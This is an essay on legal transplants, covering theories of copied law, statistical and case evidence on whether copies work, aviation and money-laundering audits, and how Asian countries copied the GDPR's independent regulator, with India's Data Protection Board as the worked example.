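# What gets lost when safety rules are copied from one legal system to another

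## What is a legal transplant, and why might a copied law change?

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that one legal system takes from another. The copied law is the source law, and the country or state that copies it is the receiving country. In 1926, for example, the new Turkish republic under Kemal Atatürk enacted a civil code based on Switzerland's, as part of a turn from Islamic to secular law. Most of the population resisted the change, and *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) describes official and unofficial law as still existing side by side in Turkey.

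Copying of this kind is an old and common way to make law. Japan's imperial court adopted the codes of Tang China in the eighth century. Napoleon's armies brought the French civil code of 1804 to much of Europe, and many countries kept it, or a version of it, after his defeat. Scholars dispute how much of a rule carries over. A statute is easy to translate, but the judges who interpret it, the officials who apply it and the groups that pressed for it remain in the original country.

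### Four accounts of what happens to a copied rule

The legal historian Alan Watson thought a rule could work without most of its original surroundings. The examples in *Legal Transplants* (Watson, 1993; first published in 1974) range from ancient Near Eastern laws on goring oxen to English law in New Zealand. One set of rules on married couples' property went from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. Peukert (2013), in *Intellectual Property*, quotes Watson's general thesis that at most times and in most places, borrowing "has been the principal way in which the law has developed."

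Watson concluded from this history that a rule that can serve both Visigoths and Californians can hardly express the character of either people. He attributed legal change to the habits of lawyers, who have to argue from authority and so prefer borrowing an existing rule to inventing one. He even thought it would be fairly easy to write a single basic code of private law for the whole Western world.

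Most of Watson's material is private law, such as contracts, property and compensation for injuries. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, cites William Ewald's study of law in the American Revolution, which roughly confirmed Watson's findings for private law but contradicted them for public law. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to data protection and AI safety, where much of the law consists of duties that a public authority has to enforce.

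In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), the German-British labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund asked when a legislature can safely use a foreign model. He imagined a scale with a carburettor at one end, which works in another car of the same type if the mechanic fits it properly, and a kidney at the other, which a new body may reject. He put international rules on shipowners' liability near the carburettor and rules on collective bargaining near the kidney.

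Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that laws are so closely tied to a nation's climate, religion, trade and customs that they would suit another nation only by great coincidence. Kahn-Freund replied that industrial life had worn down many of those differences, while political differences had grown. He therefore tested a foreign rule by how far it depends on "a distribution of power in the foreign country which we do not share." By this he meant both constitutional arrangements, such as whether ministers answer to a parliament, and the strength of organised groups such as employers, unions, churches and consumer bodies.

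The test gives some surprising results. Divorce law touches religion and morals, yet England had recently taken even details of it from Australia and New Zealand. Labour law, in countries where people work in much the same way, travelled badly. Kahn-Freund's main exhibit was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which drew on several foreign models at once:

- The protection against unfair dismissal came from Germany, by way of an international recommendation. German courts could give workers their jobs back. British workers could get only limited compensation, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that courts do not enforce employment contracts against either side.
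- The registration of trade unions owed something to Australia. There a union had to register to take full part in compulsory arbitration, which gave it a reason to do so. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, and its register did not work.
- The rules that treated collective agreements as binding contracts came from the United States, where such agreements were usually formal documents for a single plant. British agreements were often stages in a continuous negotiation, and much depended on unwritten custom.

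Parliament repealed the act in 1974, after a long campaign by the unions, but re-enacted its protection against unfair dismissal. This is roughly what Kahn-Freund's test predicts, because he thought that individual workers' rights are easier to transplant than rules about union power. But this is a single case, and he picked it when the act was already in trouble.

Pierre Legrand's *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) denies that legal transplants happen at all. Legrand argues that a rule consists of its words and the meaning that a particular legal community gives them. Lawyers acquire the assumptions behind that meaning from their language, upbringing and training, often without noticing. When a country copies the words of a foreign law, he argues, its own lawyers give them a different meaning, so the result is a different rule with the same wording.

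His example is the 1982 English case *O'Reilly v Mackman*, in which the House of Lords required people with a public-law complaint to use a special procedure, judicial review. The sharp distinction between public and private law resembled the French one, but the French distinction had developed alongside a separate state administration and judges who were both independent and expert in administration. England lacked this background, and for years afterward it was unclear which cases counted as public law and which as private.

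Watson (2001), in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe*, replied that he had said for decades that a rule changes when another legal system adopts it. He compared this to a gardener selling a tomato seedling. The buyer plants it in different soil, with different fertiliser and sun, and it may flourish or wither. Watson complained that, on Legrand's reasoning, the tomato has not been transplanted. He also thought the argument proved too much, because if a difference in meaning makes a different rule, even one town has more than one law on cocaine. A ban there means one thing to a small dealer, another to a recreational user and another to the police.

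Watson noticed that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses. Watson defined a transplant by its origin, so any rule that a legislature copied counts, whatever happens to it later. Legrand uses the word only for a rule that keeps its meaning when it is copied. Transplants can therefore be common in Watson's sense even if there are none in Legrand's. The two still disagreed about whether shared wording brings legal systems closer. Watson thought that it does, to a considerable degree, while Legrand sees little more than similar text. Watson's definition is more useful for tracing statutes because it leaves open what the copying achieved.

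Gunther Teubner objects to the transplant metaphor for a different reason. It suggests that the new body either accepts or rejects the organ, and that the organ itself stays the same. Teubner prefers "legal irritant" because a foreign rule disturbs the law around it, and local lawyers then rebuild both into something new.

Teubner tested the idea on good faith. An EU directive of 1993 obliged Britain to treat a consumer contract term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it put the consumer at a significant disadvantage. In Germany, judges and professors had spent most of a century building an elaborate system on the same phrase, including duties to inform and cooperate, limits on the abuse of rights, and a power to rewrite contracts after great upheavals. The House of Lords had recently called a similar duty "unworkable in practice." Teubner expected English judges to work out their own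 version of good faith from the facts of particular relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, rather than reject it or reproduce the German system. He therefore expected a measure meant to unify European law to create a new difference.

Teubner also widened Kahn-Freund's test beyond politics. Some rules depend on how firms do business with one another, and others on technology, science or medicine. Such a rule will not work in a new country unless that field changes too. For instance, a duty to hire an outside auditor does little in a country with no qualified auditors.

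### Why legislatures copy

A legislature's reason for copying a law is likely to affect what it copies. Jonathan Miller's *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003) distinguishes four reasons, with examples from Argentine history. Each reason leads to different expectations about the copy.

The simplest reason to copy a law is to save effort. Drafters who face a new problem can use an existing solution, and Watson writes in a 2001 chapter on transplants that borrowing is attractive because it saves lawmakers from thinking. Such a copy is likely to stay close to the source and to contain careless faults, such as a reference to a procedure or public body that does not exist locally. Few people have a stake in the text, so there is little pressure to cut it down or to enforce it.

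Governments also copy laws under outside pressure, when a lender, trading partner or occupying power makes the law a condition of something the country wants. Graziadei reports that the World Bank supported 330 rule-of-law projects between 1990 and the mid-2000s, at a cost of almost $3 billion. A government under this kind of pressure would probably copy whatever the outsider checks and little more. Outsiders can read a statute from abroad more easily than they can observe how officials enforce it, so the government is likely to copy the text more faithfully than the enforcement. Enforcement may also weaken once the government gets what it wanted.

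Miller calls a copy entrepreneurial if a local promoter gains from it. Robert Torrens seems to have been such a promoter. According to Graziadei, Torrens campaigned in nineteenth-century South Australia for a land registration system he claimed to have invented, though Ulrich Hübbe, a German immigrant, had modelled it on the practice of the Hanseatic cities. The campaign succeeded, and Torrens became chief registrar. A promoter like this has a reason to stay and make the law work, or at least to look after the provisions that bring him a post, a market or a reputation. Provisions that no promoter benefits from are more likely to be neglected or changed.

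Finally, a government may copy a law to gain legitimacy from a respected model. Argentina's constitution of 1853 drew heavily on that of the United States, and Argentine judges later consulted American precedents. A copy made for this reason will probably keep the most recognisable wording, because the government largely wants the model to be recognised. Whether the wording has any effect depends on whether the people in power want to accept a constraint or only to appear to accept one.

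Most copied laws were adopted for a mix of these motives, so it is hard to test the expectations one at a time. Economists have used statistics to study the separate question of whether copied laws work worse overall.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Only one of its two forms is a legal transplant.

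In the *de facto* form, companies spread the rule. A firm that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to run one product or process under the strictest rules than to maintain several versions. If it cannot afford to leave the European market, and cannot easily separate its European business from the rest, it will follow the EU rule everywhere. People in other countries then benefit from the practice but have no right to it. The firm can drop the practice, and they may have no local authority to complain to.

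In the *de jure* form, foreign legislatures enact rules modelled on the EU's. Bradford argues that the *de facto* form often leads to this, because companies that already bear the cost of complying with EU rules want their domestic competitors to bear it too, and lobby for a similar law at home.

If multinationals in a receiving country treat personal data carefully, they may be obeying the local copy of the law, or they may be running the system they built for Europe. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether the copied law works. The conduct of purely local firms and the actions of the local regulator are better evidence.

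### The GDPR and frontier AI safety law

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's law on personal data, in force since 2018 and the model for many privacy laws elsewhere. It requires organisations to have a legal ground for using information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights to see and correct it. Each member state has an independent regulator that ministers cannot instruct, with its own staff and budget and protection from dismissal. The regulator can investigate and, for the most serious breaches, impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also complain to the regulator, go to court and claim compensation. Other countries have a practical reason to follow this model, because the EU can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data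 to flow there freely.

Frontier AI safety law is much younger. It applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and usually identifies those models by a training compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its at 10^26. These laws may require a developer to write a safety framework, a plan for finding, judging and reducing severe risks. They may also require evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behavior, and reports to an authority about serious incidents. Some laws and proposals add a third-party audit, a check by an independent body on whether the developer has done what it should. It is disputed whether the later laws copied the earlier ones or drew on ideas already common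 in the industry.

### How to tell what a copy has lost

Comparing two statutes can show whether the wording was copied. That would not have been enough to show how the law would work in Britain in 1971, when British law included a union register but no arbitration system to give unions a reason to join it. For each provision, then, there are three things to find out.

1. What does the text say, compared with the source law?
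2. What institution stands behind it? A duty may need an authority with legal powers, staff and money. It may also need an implementing decree, the detailed rules that a government issues under a statute, often to fix who is covered and from when.
3. Has anyone used it? A regulator may have opened a case, a court may have awarded compensation, or a company may have filed a report.

The answers lead to one of five outcomes for each provision. A provision is "dropped" if it is absent from the copy, "weakened" if it is present with less force, and "hollow" if it is present but lacks something it needs to take effect. It is "kept" if it is much the same, and "strengthened" if the receiving country made it stronger. In the British act, the remedy for unfair dismissal was weakened and the union register was hollow.

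Suppose a source law has one sentence on incidents: "A developer shall report every serious incident to the Safety Authority within 72 hours, on pain of a fine." Three countries copy that sentence, and each leaves out one element.

| Missing element | Text of the copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A developer shall report every serious incident within 72 hours, on pain of a fine. | Hollow |
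| Deadline | A developer shall report every serious incident to the Safety Authority, on pain of a fine. | Weakened |
| Penalty | A developer shall report every serious incident to the Safety Authority within 72 hours. | Weakened |

The duty cannot take effect without a recipient, even though the deadline and the fine look strict. The developer does not know whom to tell, and no authority can notice a missing report. The same problem is less visible if the copy says "the competent authority" and the government never names one, in which case the text passes the first test but fails the second.

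The copy without a deadline still produces reports, but a developer that waits eight months can argue that it has complied. Under the copy without a penalty, developers still know exactly what to do, but an unwilling one has little reason to do it. This copy is weaker than the source but not hollow, since reports can still arrive and the authority can still act on them. The penalty may also be in another chapter of the statute, so someone has to read the whole law before classifying the copy. If a country leaves out all three elements, the rule is only "A developer shall report every serious incident," which a checklist of national laws would probably still record as a reporting duty.

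Evidence of use needs more care than the other two kinds. An authority may have received no reports because developers ignore the law, because no serious incident has occurred, or because the law took effect last month. A lack of reports is therefore not enough to call a provision hollow; the provision must also lack something identifiable. The source law needs the same scrutiny as the copy, because its regulator may rarely use its powers under the statute. If neither country has ever imposed a fine, the absence of fines in the receiving country is not evidence that anything was lost in copying.

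## Do copied laws work worse, and which parts fail first?

Countries that copied foreign law without adapting it or knowing it well beforehand tend to have weaker legal institutions today. The main statistical evidence comes from *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001), which compared 49 non-socialist countries and found a large gap in the strength of legal institutions between those that had received foreign law under good conditions and those that had not. Because this evidence covers whole legal systems, finding out which parts of a copied law fail requires looking at single rules and at fields such as aviation, where outsiders inspect each part separately.

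### A comparison of 49 countries

The sample came from La Porta and colleagues, economists who had argued in the 1990s that the content of a country's law mattered most. They found that countries with English common law protected investors better than countries with French civil law. Berkowitz and colleagues asked whether the way the law arrived mattered more than which law it was.

They classed ten countries as "origins", which had developed their legal order largely from within: Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants, most of which received European law in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. A transplant counted as receptive if it met at least one of two conditions:

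- Adaptation. Lawmakers had made an informed choice and fitted the law to local conditions. Japan's first drafts of its civil and commercial codes followed French law, but the final versions relied mostly on German law and left room for local custom.
- Familiarity. The population already knew the basic principles, through a recent shared legal history or through migration. Australia, Canada and New Zealand met this condition because English settlers brought English law with them. The test ignored the indigenous peoples from whom the settlers seized power.

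Eleven countries passed and 28, including Colombia, failed. In the mid-nineteenth century Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but left out a rule requiring state approval for new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. Near the end of the century it followed Chile and made approval compulsory, although most other countries had relaxed the rule by then.

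"Legality" was the name that Berkowitz and colleagues gave to the effectiveness of legal institutions. They combined five survey scores for the years 1980 to 1995, covering the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break its contracts. On the combined index the 49 countries ranged from about 8.5 to 21.9. The regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant, gave this result:

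legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if in the French legal family) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD)

For two countries that received English law and are outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, the formula predicts a score of 16.7 if the country was receptive and 13.7 if it was unreceptive. That difference is 70% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries' scores spread. Receptive countries that copied their law did about as well as the countries where the law originated, so copying by itself did not lower scores.

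Berkowitz and colleagues also used existing indices to compare how well each country's statutes protected shareholders and creditors. For shareholder rights, unreceptive transplants scored 2.9 and origins 3.0. For creditor rights, they scored 2.6 and 2.0. Neither difference was statistically significant. The written law was about as protective in both groups, although the courts and officials behind it were much less effective in the unreceptive transplants.

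The study also estimated that Colombia's national income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if the country had been a receptive transplant. The estimate is right only if the way laws were copied caused the weak institutions, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was the only cause.

Receptiveness was often related to colonial history. Many of the 28 unreceptive countries were colonies where Europeans ruled a large local population, while most of the countries that qualified as receptive only because the law was familiar were places where Europeans had settled in large numbers. Those settlers brought money, schooling and political demands as well as law, and economists led by Daron Acemoglu have traced differences in today's institutions to where early settlers could survive. A variable for legal familiarity would therefore partly reflect these other effects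 of settlement.

The two groups also barely overlap in wealth. Only four unreceptive countries (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey) belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, and only three of the other 21 countries (Argentina, Chile and Israel) did not. An estimate that holds membership constant therefore depends heavily on these seven countries. Membership may also be a result of good institutions, as Berkowitz and colleagues acknowledged, in which case holding it constant hides part of the effect. Income was closely correlated with legality too (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so rich countries may simply be able to afford better courts.

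The researchers used judgement to classify countries, and they could know which ones had ended up with good courts. The results changed little when they treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, or when they moved the United States, Norway and Finland from origins to receptive transplants. With a different legality index, for 1997 and 1998, the effect grew to 87% of a standard deviation. These checks reduce doubts about how particular countries were classified, but they don't rule out the influence of hindsight.

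Another problem is that South Korea counts as unreceptive because Japan imposed its codes there during colonial rule, which is weak evidence about a privacy law that South Korea's own parliament passed a century later. The legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt contrasts static and dynamic views of legal transplants in a critique of this kind of research, and questions how reliably anyone can assign countries to legal families. The legality index measures opinions about courts and governments in general, not whether anyone used a particular copied rule.

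### A duty that Japanese courts left unused

Japan, one of the eleven receptive countries, copied the company director's duty of loyalty from American law in 1950, but the rule had almost no effect for decades. Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt studied it in *Re-examining Legal Transplants* (2003).

American law distinguishes a director's duty of care from the duty of loyalty. A director who approves a large loan without reading the papers may breach the duty of care. Steering a profitable contract to a relative's firm breaches the duty of loyalty because it puts a personal interest ahead of the company's.

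Japan adopted the duty during the American occupation, as part of a broad revision of its Commercial Code. The copy was close to its source. Mark West's *Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law* traces both the Japanese code and the model act on which most American states base their company statutes to a single Illinois law of 1933. West compared the two from 1950 to 2000, using nearly 30,000 observations, and found that they diverged.

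The new provision required directors to perform their duties faithfully on the company's behalf. Japanese directors already owed a duty of care, and lawyers argued over whether the provision added anything. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that it merely spelled out the existing duty. Kanda and Milhaupt found that for almost forty years Japanese courts did not apply the duty of loyalty separately from the duty of care.

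Some of the reasons lay in the surrounding law. The code already had specific rules for the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a director's contracts with the company, so judges seldom needed a general duty. Shareholders also had little reason to invoke one. They could sue a director on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, but any damages went to the company and the court fee rose with the amount claimed. A shareholder who sued over a large loss therefore risked a large fee for a small share of the benefit.

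Other reasons lay in how Japanese firms worked. Most directors of large companies had spent their careers there and hoped to keep their colleagues' respect, and a company's main bank usually watched its management closely. Kanda and Milhaupt distinguish a rule's "micro-fit" with the law around it from its "macro-fit" with the wider economy. In 1950, the duty of loyalty fit poorly in both ways. Teubner similarly argues that some rules depend on how firms do business, but Kanda and Milhaupt could observe what happened when the conditions around a rule changed.

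Courts began to apply the duty in the late 1980s, for instance against a director who recruited the company's employees for a rival business. The collapse of share and land prices in the early 1990s weakened the banks and gave shareholders more losses to sue over. In 1993 the legislature cut the fee for a derivative suit to a flat ¥8,200, about $75 at the time, and the number of suits rose sharply.

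In September 2000 a court in Osaka held eleven present and past directors of Daiwa Bank liable for a record $775 million over a trading scandal. Aronson compares the judgment with leading American cases. It is evidence that derivative suits had become a serious threat to directors, but because it rested on the duty of care and on breaches of the law, it is only indirect evidence about the duty of loyalty.

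The first loyalty cases came a few years before the fee cut, so cheaper suits cannot be the whole explanation. For most of its first forty years the provision had little effect, because the Supreme Court's reading gave it no content of its own and few shareholders could afford to test that reading. It later gained force from changes in procedure and the economy, although the legislature had not rewritten the duty itself. A provision that looks useless ten or twenty years after it is copied may therefore still be worth having, though this evidence comes from one duty in one rich country with working courts.

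### Isomorphic mimicry

In biology, mimicry is a resemblance that protects an animal. An edible butterfly that looks like a poisonous one is less likely to be eaten. According to Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012), the idea reached the sociology of organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly through Walter Powell and Paul DiMaggio, and "mimicry" later became a buzzword in development policy. The word had described an advantage for the mimic, but it came to be used as a criticism.

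In *Looking Like a State*, the development scholars Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked how decades of reform by poor countries and their donors could produce so little ability to govern. Part of their answer is "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government adopts the outward forms of institutions that work elsewhere "to camouflage a persistent lack of function." In a later chapter, *Looking like a state*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe the result as confusing form with function, so that looking like a working institution substitutes for being one.

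Copied company law seems to have worked poorly in Russia after communism. Berkowitz and colleagues report that Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in the region, but companies systematically violated shareholders' rights and surveys found the courts ineffective. Such a law can still impress donors and investors, which is consistent with Miller's account of copying under outside pressure.

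Pritchett and colleagues describe a second problem, "premature load bearing". Reformers place unrealistic demands on a new institution, and its failure to meet them undermines local learning and political support. Suppose a country, acting in good faith, creates a data protection authority with twenty staff and gives it every task of a large European regulator from the first day. Complaints pile up, the public stops filing them, and ministers see no reason to increase the budget. The authority might have done better with one task and more time.

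"Mimicry" is an awkward label for every institution that looks right and does little. An idle regulator may exist for show, lack money, or have inherited a rule that nobody needs yet, and these cases look alike from outside. In 1975, Japan's duty of loyalty could easily have been mistaken for mimicry because it looked American and had no separate use. The label would be better supported by evidence about motives or money, such as a government advertising its new regulator abroad and then refusing to appoint its members.

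### Eight parts of aviation safety, scored separately

Almost every country has agreed to follow the same basic rules on civil aviation, under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the detailed standards, has audited national authorities since 1999. Its auditors judge each state's oversight of airlines, airports and other aviation bodies on eight "critical elements". The global scores below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, published in 2025.

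| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that lets inspectors see aircraft, facilities and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules that follow the international standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with defined tasks, enough qualified people and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
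| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records for technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment, transport and safety information for those staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and firms before they may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned and continuing inspections of those already approved | 58.6% | 63.1% |
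| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A process for correcting known problems in time, with enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

A score is the share of applicable audit questions on which the country satisfied the auditors. ICAO had 790 questions in the period up to 2024. If 700 of them applied to a country and it satisfied the auditors on 490, its overall score would be 70%. The figures in the table are averages for 159 countries, so 78.3% for legislation does not mean that 78.3% of countries have an adequate law.

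Legislation scores highest and the resolution of safety issues lowest, with surveillance and qualified staff only slightly above it. The gap between legislation and the resolution of safety issues grew from about 19 percentage points in 2014 to 21 in 2024. Over those ten years, scores for the first five elements, which concern laws, organisation and resources, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the last three, which ICAO groups as "implementation", rose by an average of 3.7. ICAO has since put the overall average for 2025 at 69%. In its July 2026 announcement, it named the same three weak areas but gave no score for each element.

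Staffing was the weakest element in 2014 and gained the most, almost 15 points. This suggests that a shortage of trained people is slow to fix but not permanent. Resolution hardly changed by comparison. A foreign course can help a ministry train inspectors, but an inspector who wants to ground the national airline may have to confront the ministry that owns it.

Licensing scores about as well as operating regulations, which is surprising because it requires real work. The likely reason is that an applicant brings the documents to the authority and cannot operate without its approval. After approval, the authority has to go out and look for problems, and the licence holder has little reason to help. If this explanation is right, a duty that a company must meet before it can do business is more likely to work after being copied than one that depends on later inspection.

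The regional scores show the divide more clearly. At the end of 2024, Western and Central Africa scored 82.6% for legislation, close to the 84.5% of the region that covers Europe and the North Atlantic. But it scored 48.5% for surveillance, against 76.8%, and 35.7% for resolving safety issues, against 70.5%. Comparing only their aviation laws would make the two regions look alike. Legislation is not always the strongest area, however. In Asia and the Pacific, licensing scored 75.0% and legislation 69.0%.

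A national rule that matched international standards when the country adopted it can fall behind as those standards change. ICAO reports that countries that took or adapted their regulations from elsewhere have better results on legislation, but 35% of them have no full process for updating those regulations. A third of all member states have trouble amending their aviation laws or regulations in time. A country can copy a regulation in a few months but may lack the lawyers and engineers to maintain it.

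Accident investigation is weak in its written rules as well as in practice. It scored 56.1%, the lowest of the eight subject areas into which ICAO also sorts its questions, compared with 82.5% for airworthiness. Auditors found that many countries lacked adequate laws and procedures for investigating accidents, or the people and money to do it. ICAO adds that a late start may have contributed to the low score, since the audits didn't cover accident investigation until 2005, six years after they began covering airworthiness.

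### Limits of the aviation scores

The scores separate written rules from practice less cleanly than the names of the elements suggest. Even for surveillance and resolving safety issues, the standards require a "documented" process, which a country can write without following. The true gap between laws and enforcement may therefore be wider than the published one. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that before ICAO introduced new questions on safety management in August 2026, it trained more than 110 auditors, partly in how to tell whether a process is meaningfully applied or merely exists.

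The audit method may also explain part of the difference in progress. ICAO can check some corrections from its headquarters, without visiting the country, but it does this mainly for questions about legislation, regulations, policies and procedures. Improvements to these documents can therefore show up in the scores sooner than improvements in inspection.

Some of the results are old. ICAO has 193 member states, and it carried out almost 100 activities between 2022 and 2024, including workshops and repeat visits. Serkan Simitcioglu, the official in charge of the audits, sees a "clear need" to consider a time limit on old results. The global comparison also leaves out 34 countries, among them Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, which ICAO has never audited.

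An audit's age matters because scores can fall. Among countries with more than one audit under the current system, ICAO counted 50 cases where the result improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 where it worsened, by an average of 15. The overall average rises slowly every year, which hides these declines. Some of them may be due to new questions or stricter auditors, but changes of this size suggest that an authority can lose abilities.

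The scores are difficult to check against accidents. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years, and the actual number is far lower. But aircraft technology also improved over that period, as ICAO acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits. A single country usually has too few fatal accidents for a useful comparison. In 2025 there were only four worldwide on the scheduled commercial flights that ICAO tracks, and one of them caused 260 of the 387 deaths. Most countries had no fatal accidents, whether their oversight was good or bad.

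The scores also cannot show that copying caused a weakness. Nearly all countries follow the same standards, so there is no comparable group that wrote its own, and surveillance may be harder than legislation everywhere. Consistent with this, Europe also scores lower on surveillance and resolution than on legislation, though the drop is larger in Western and Central Africa.

### Rules and results on money laundering

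The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations. A country that does badly in an evaluation can end up on a public list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it. Governments therefore have a strong reason to satisfy the evaluators.

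Since 2013 the FATF's method has included two sets of ratings for each country. "Technical compliance" covers the laws, regulations and powers that the Recommendations require, each rated from non-compliant to compliant. "Effectiveness" covers eleven results, such as whether banks report suspicious payments and whether prosecutors convict launderers, each rated low, moderate, substantial or high. Evaluators visit the country, interview officials and firms, and ask for case files and statistics. These ratings come closer than the aviation audits to separating what a law says from how it is used.

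The gap between having the required laws and making them work is very large. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), which covers 120 jurisdictions, put satisfactory technical compliance at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. Yet 97% of the jurisdictions had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other private firms to prevent laundering. Launderers often hide behind companies with secret owners. About 52% of jurisdictions had the laws needed to identify the real owners, but only 9% met the standard for effectiveness.

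Some of this gap comes from the timing of the ratings. After an evaluation, a country can pass a missing law and ask for a better technical rating within a year or two, but its effectiveness ratings normally stay the same until the next full evaluation, which may be a decade away. The two scales also differ, and "substantial" effectiveness may not be as easy to reach as "largely compliant" law. The 2022 figures therefore support the claim that practice lags behind written law, but the difference between 52% and 9% does not measure the lag exactly.

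They also don't establish whether any of this reduces crime. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so evaluators rely on convictions, confiscations and reports from banks. A country may have few convictions because little money is laundered there or because its investigators fail to detect it.

Countries that weren't pressured to adopt the rules can also perform poorly. The United States helped found the FATF and write its standards, but in 2016 FATF evaluators gave the country the lowest possible effectiveness rating on company ownership. In this case the law was missing too, since most states let people form a company without naming its real owner.

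## What happened to the independent regulator when Asian countries copied the GDPR?

Japan and South Korea have data protection regulators with most of the independence that the GDPR requires. India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia have left theirs under closer government control. In November 2026, India had still not appointed anyone to the board described in its law, and Indonesia had still not created the agency described in its own.

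Some of the seven laws predate the GDPR. Japan's dates from 2003, Malaysia's from 2010 and South Korea's from 2011, and their drafters drew on older models, including the EU's 1995 data protection directive. That directive already required independent regulators. All three countries have amended their laws since the EU adopted the GDPR. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025) found in *Global norms and regional innovation* that Southeast Asian countries have widely copied European rules on consent and individual rights, while the choice of institution remains contested.

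### What the GDPR requires of a regulator

The requirements are in Articles 51 to 59 of the GDPR, which make up the CNPD's *CHAPTER VI* (the CNPD is Luxembourg's own regulator). They concern five things:

- Instructions. The authority's members may not seek or take instructions from anybody, and must stay free of indirect influence too.
- Tenure. A term lasts at least four years. A country can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job.
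- Staff and money. The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members. It has a separate, public budget, and the country must give it enough people, money and premises to do its work.
- Reach. The authority supervises public bodies as well as companies. Courts acting as courts are exempt.
- Powers. It can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, demand information, enter premises and ban a use of data.

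The GDPR lets a government appoint the regulator's members if the procedure is transparent, so appointment by ministers is not in itself a loss. What ministers can do afterwards matters more to the comparison. Not every security exemption is a loss either, because national security lies outside the GDPR and a separate EU directive covers the police. Each member state may also decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

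The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted independence strictly. In 2012 it ruled against Austria under the 1995 directive, although the members of Austria's data protection commission were legally free from instructions. The official who managed the commission's daily work had a superior in the federal civil service, the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to information about all the commission's work. The Court held that these links left room for indirect influence. Two years later it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early. European governments have not always respected their regulators' independence either, but they were subject to a court that could correct them.

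### India's board

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) creates India's Data Protection Board to hear cases and impose penalties. The Act calls the Board an "independent body", but it does not ban instructions to the Board or include a section on a separate budget for it. The central government appoints the members, decides how many there are, and can remove a member after a hearing. The Board needs the government's approval before it appoints staff. One ground for disqualifying a member is abusing the position in a way that makes it against the public interest for the member to stay.

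Members of India's Data Protection Board serve two years, half the European minimum, and can be reappointed. Surya (2023) warned in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a briefing from the Indian research organisation PRS Legislative Research, that short, renewable terms may affect the Board's independence. The government decides who is reappointed, and a member who wants a second term may soon have to rule on a case against one of its ministries. However, the Act bars the government from cutting members' pay after appointing them.

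Officials also dominate the selection. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the country's most senior civil servant leads the committee that recommends a chairperson. The rest of that committee consists of the top officials for law and information technology and two outside experts. The technology ministry's top official leads the committee that recommends the regulator's other members. The government sets up both committees and makes the final choice.

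The Board has less freedom to act than a European regulator. It can summon witnesses and demand documents, much as a civil court can. But it can open an inquiry only after a company reports a data breach, a person complains, a government refers a matter to it or a court directs it to act. It could not open one based only on a newspaper report that a popular app was secretly copying contact lists. The Board may not block access to premises, or seize equipment if this would disrupt a firm's daily work. The government, rather than the Board, makes the detailed rules under the Act.

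The government's power to exempt state bodies is probably the largest departure from the European model. The Act covers the state by default, but the central government can exempt any state body by publishing a notice, on grounds that include national security, friendly relations with foreign states and public order. An exempt body has no duties under the Act, not even to keep data secure or report a breach, and the Board has no authority over its handling of data. The exemption also covers the central government's handling of any data the body passes to it. For five years after the Act starts, the government can also exempt any organisation, public or private, from any provision.

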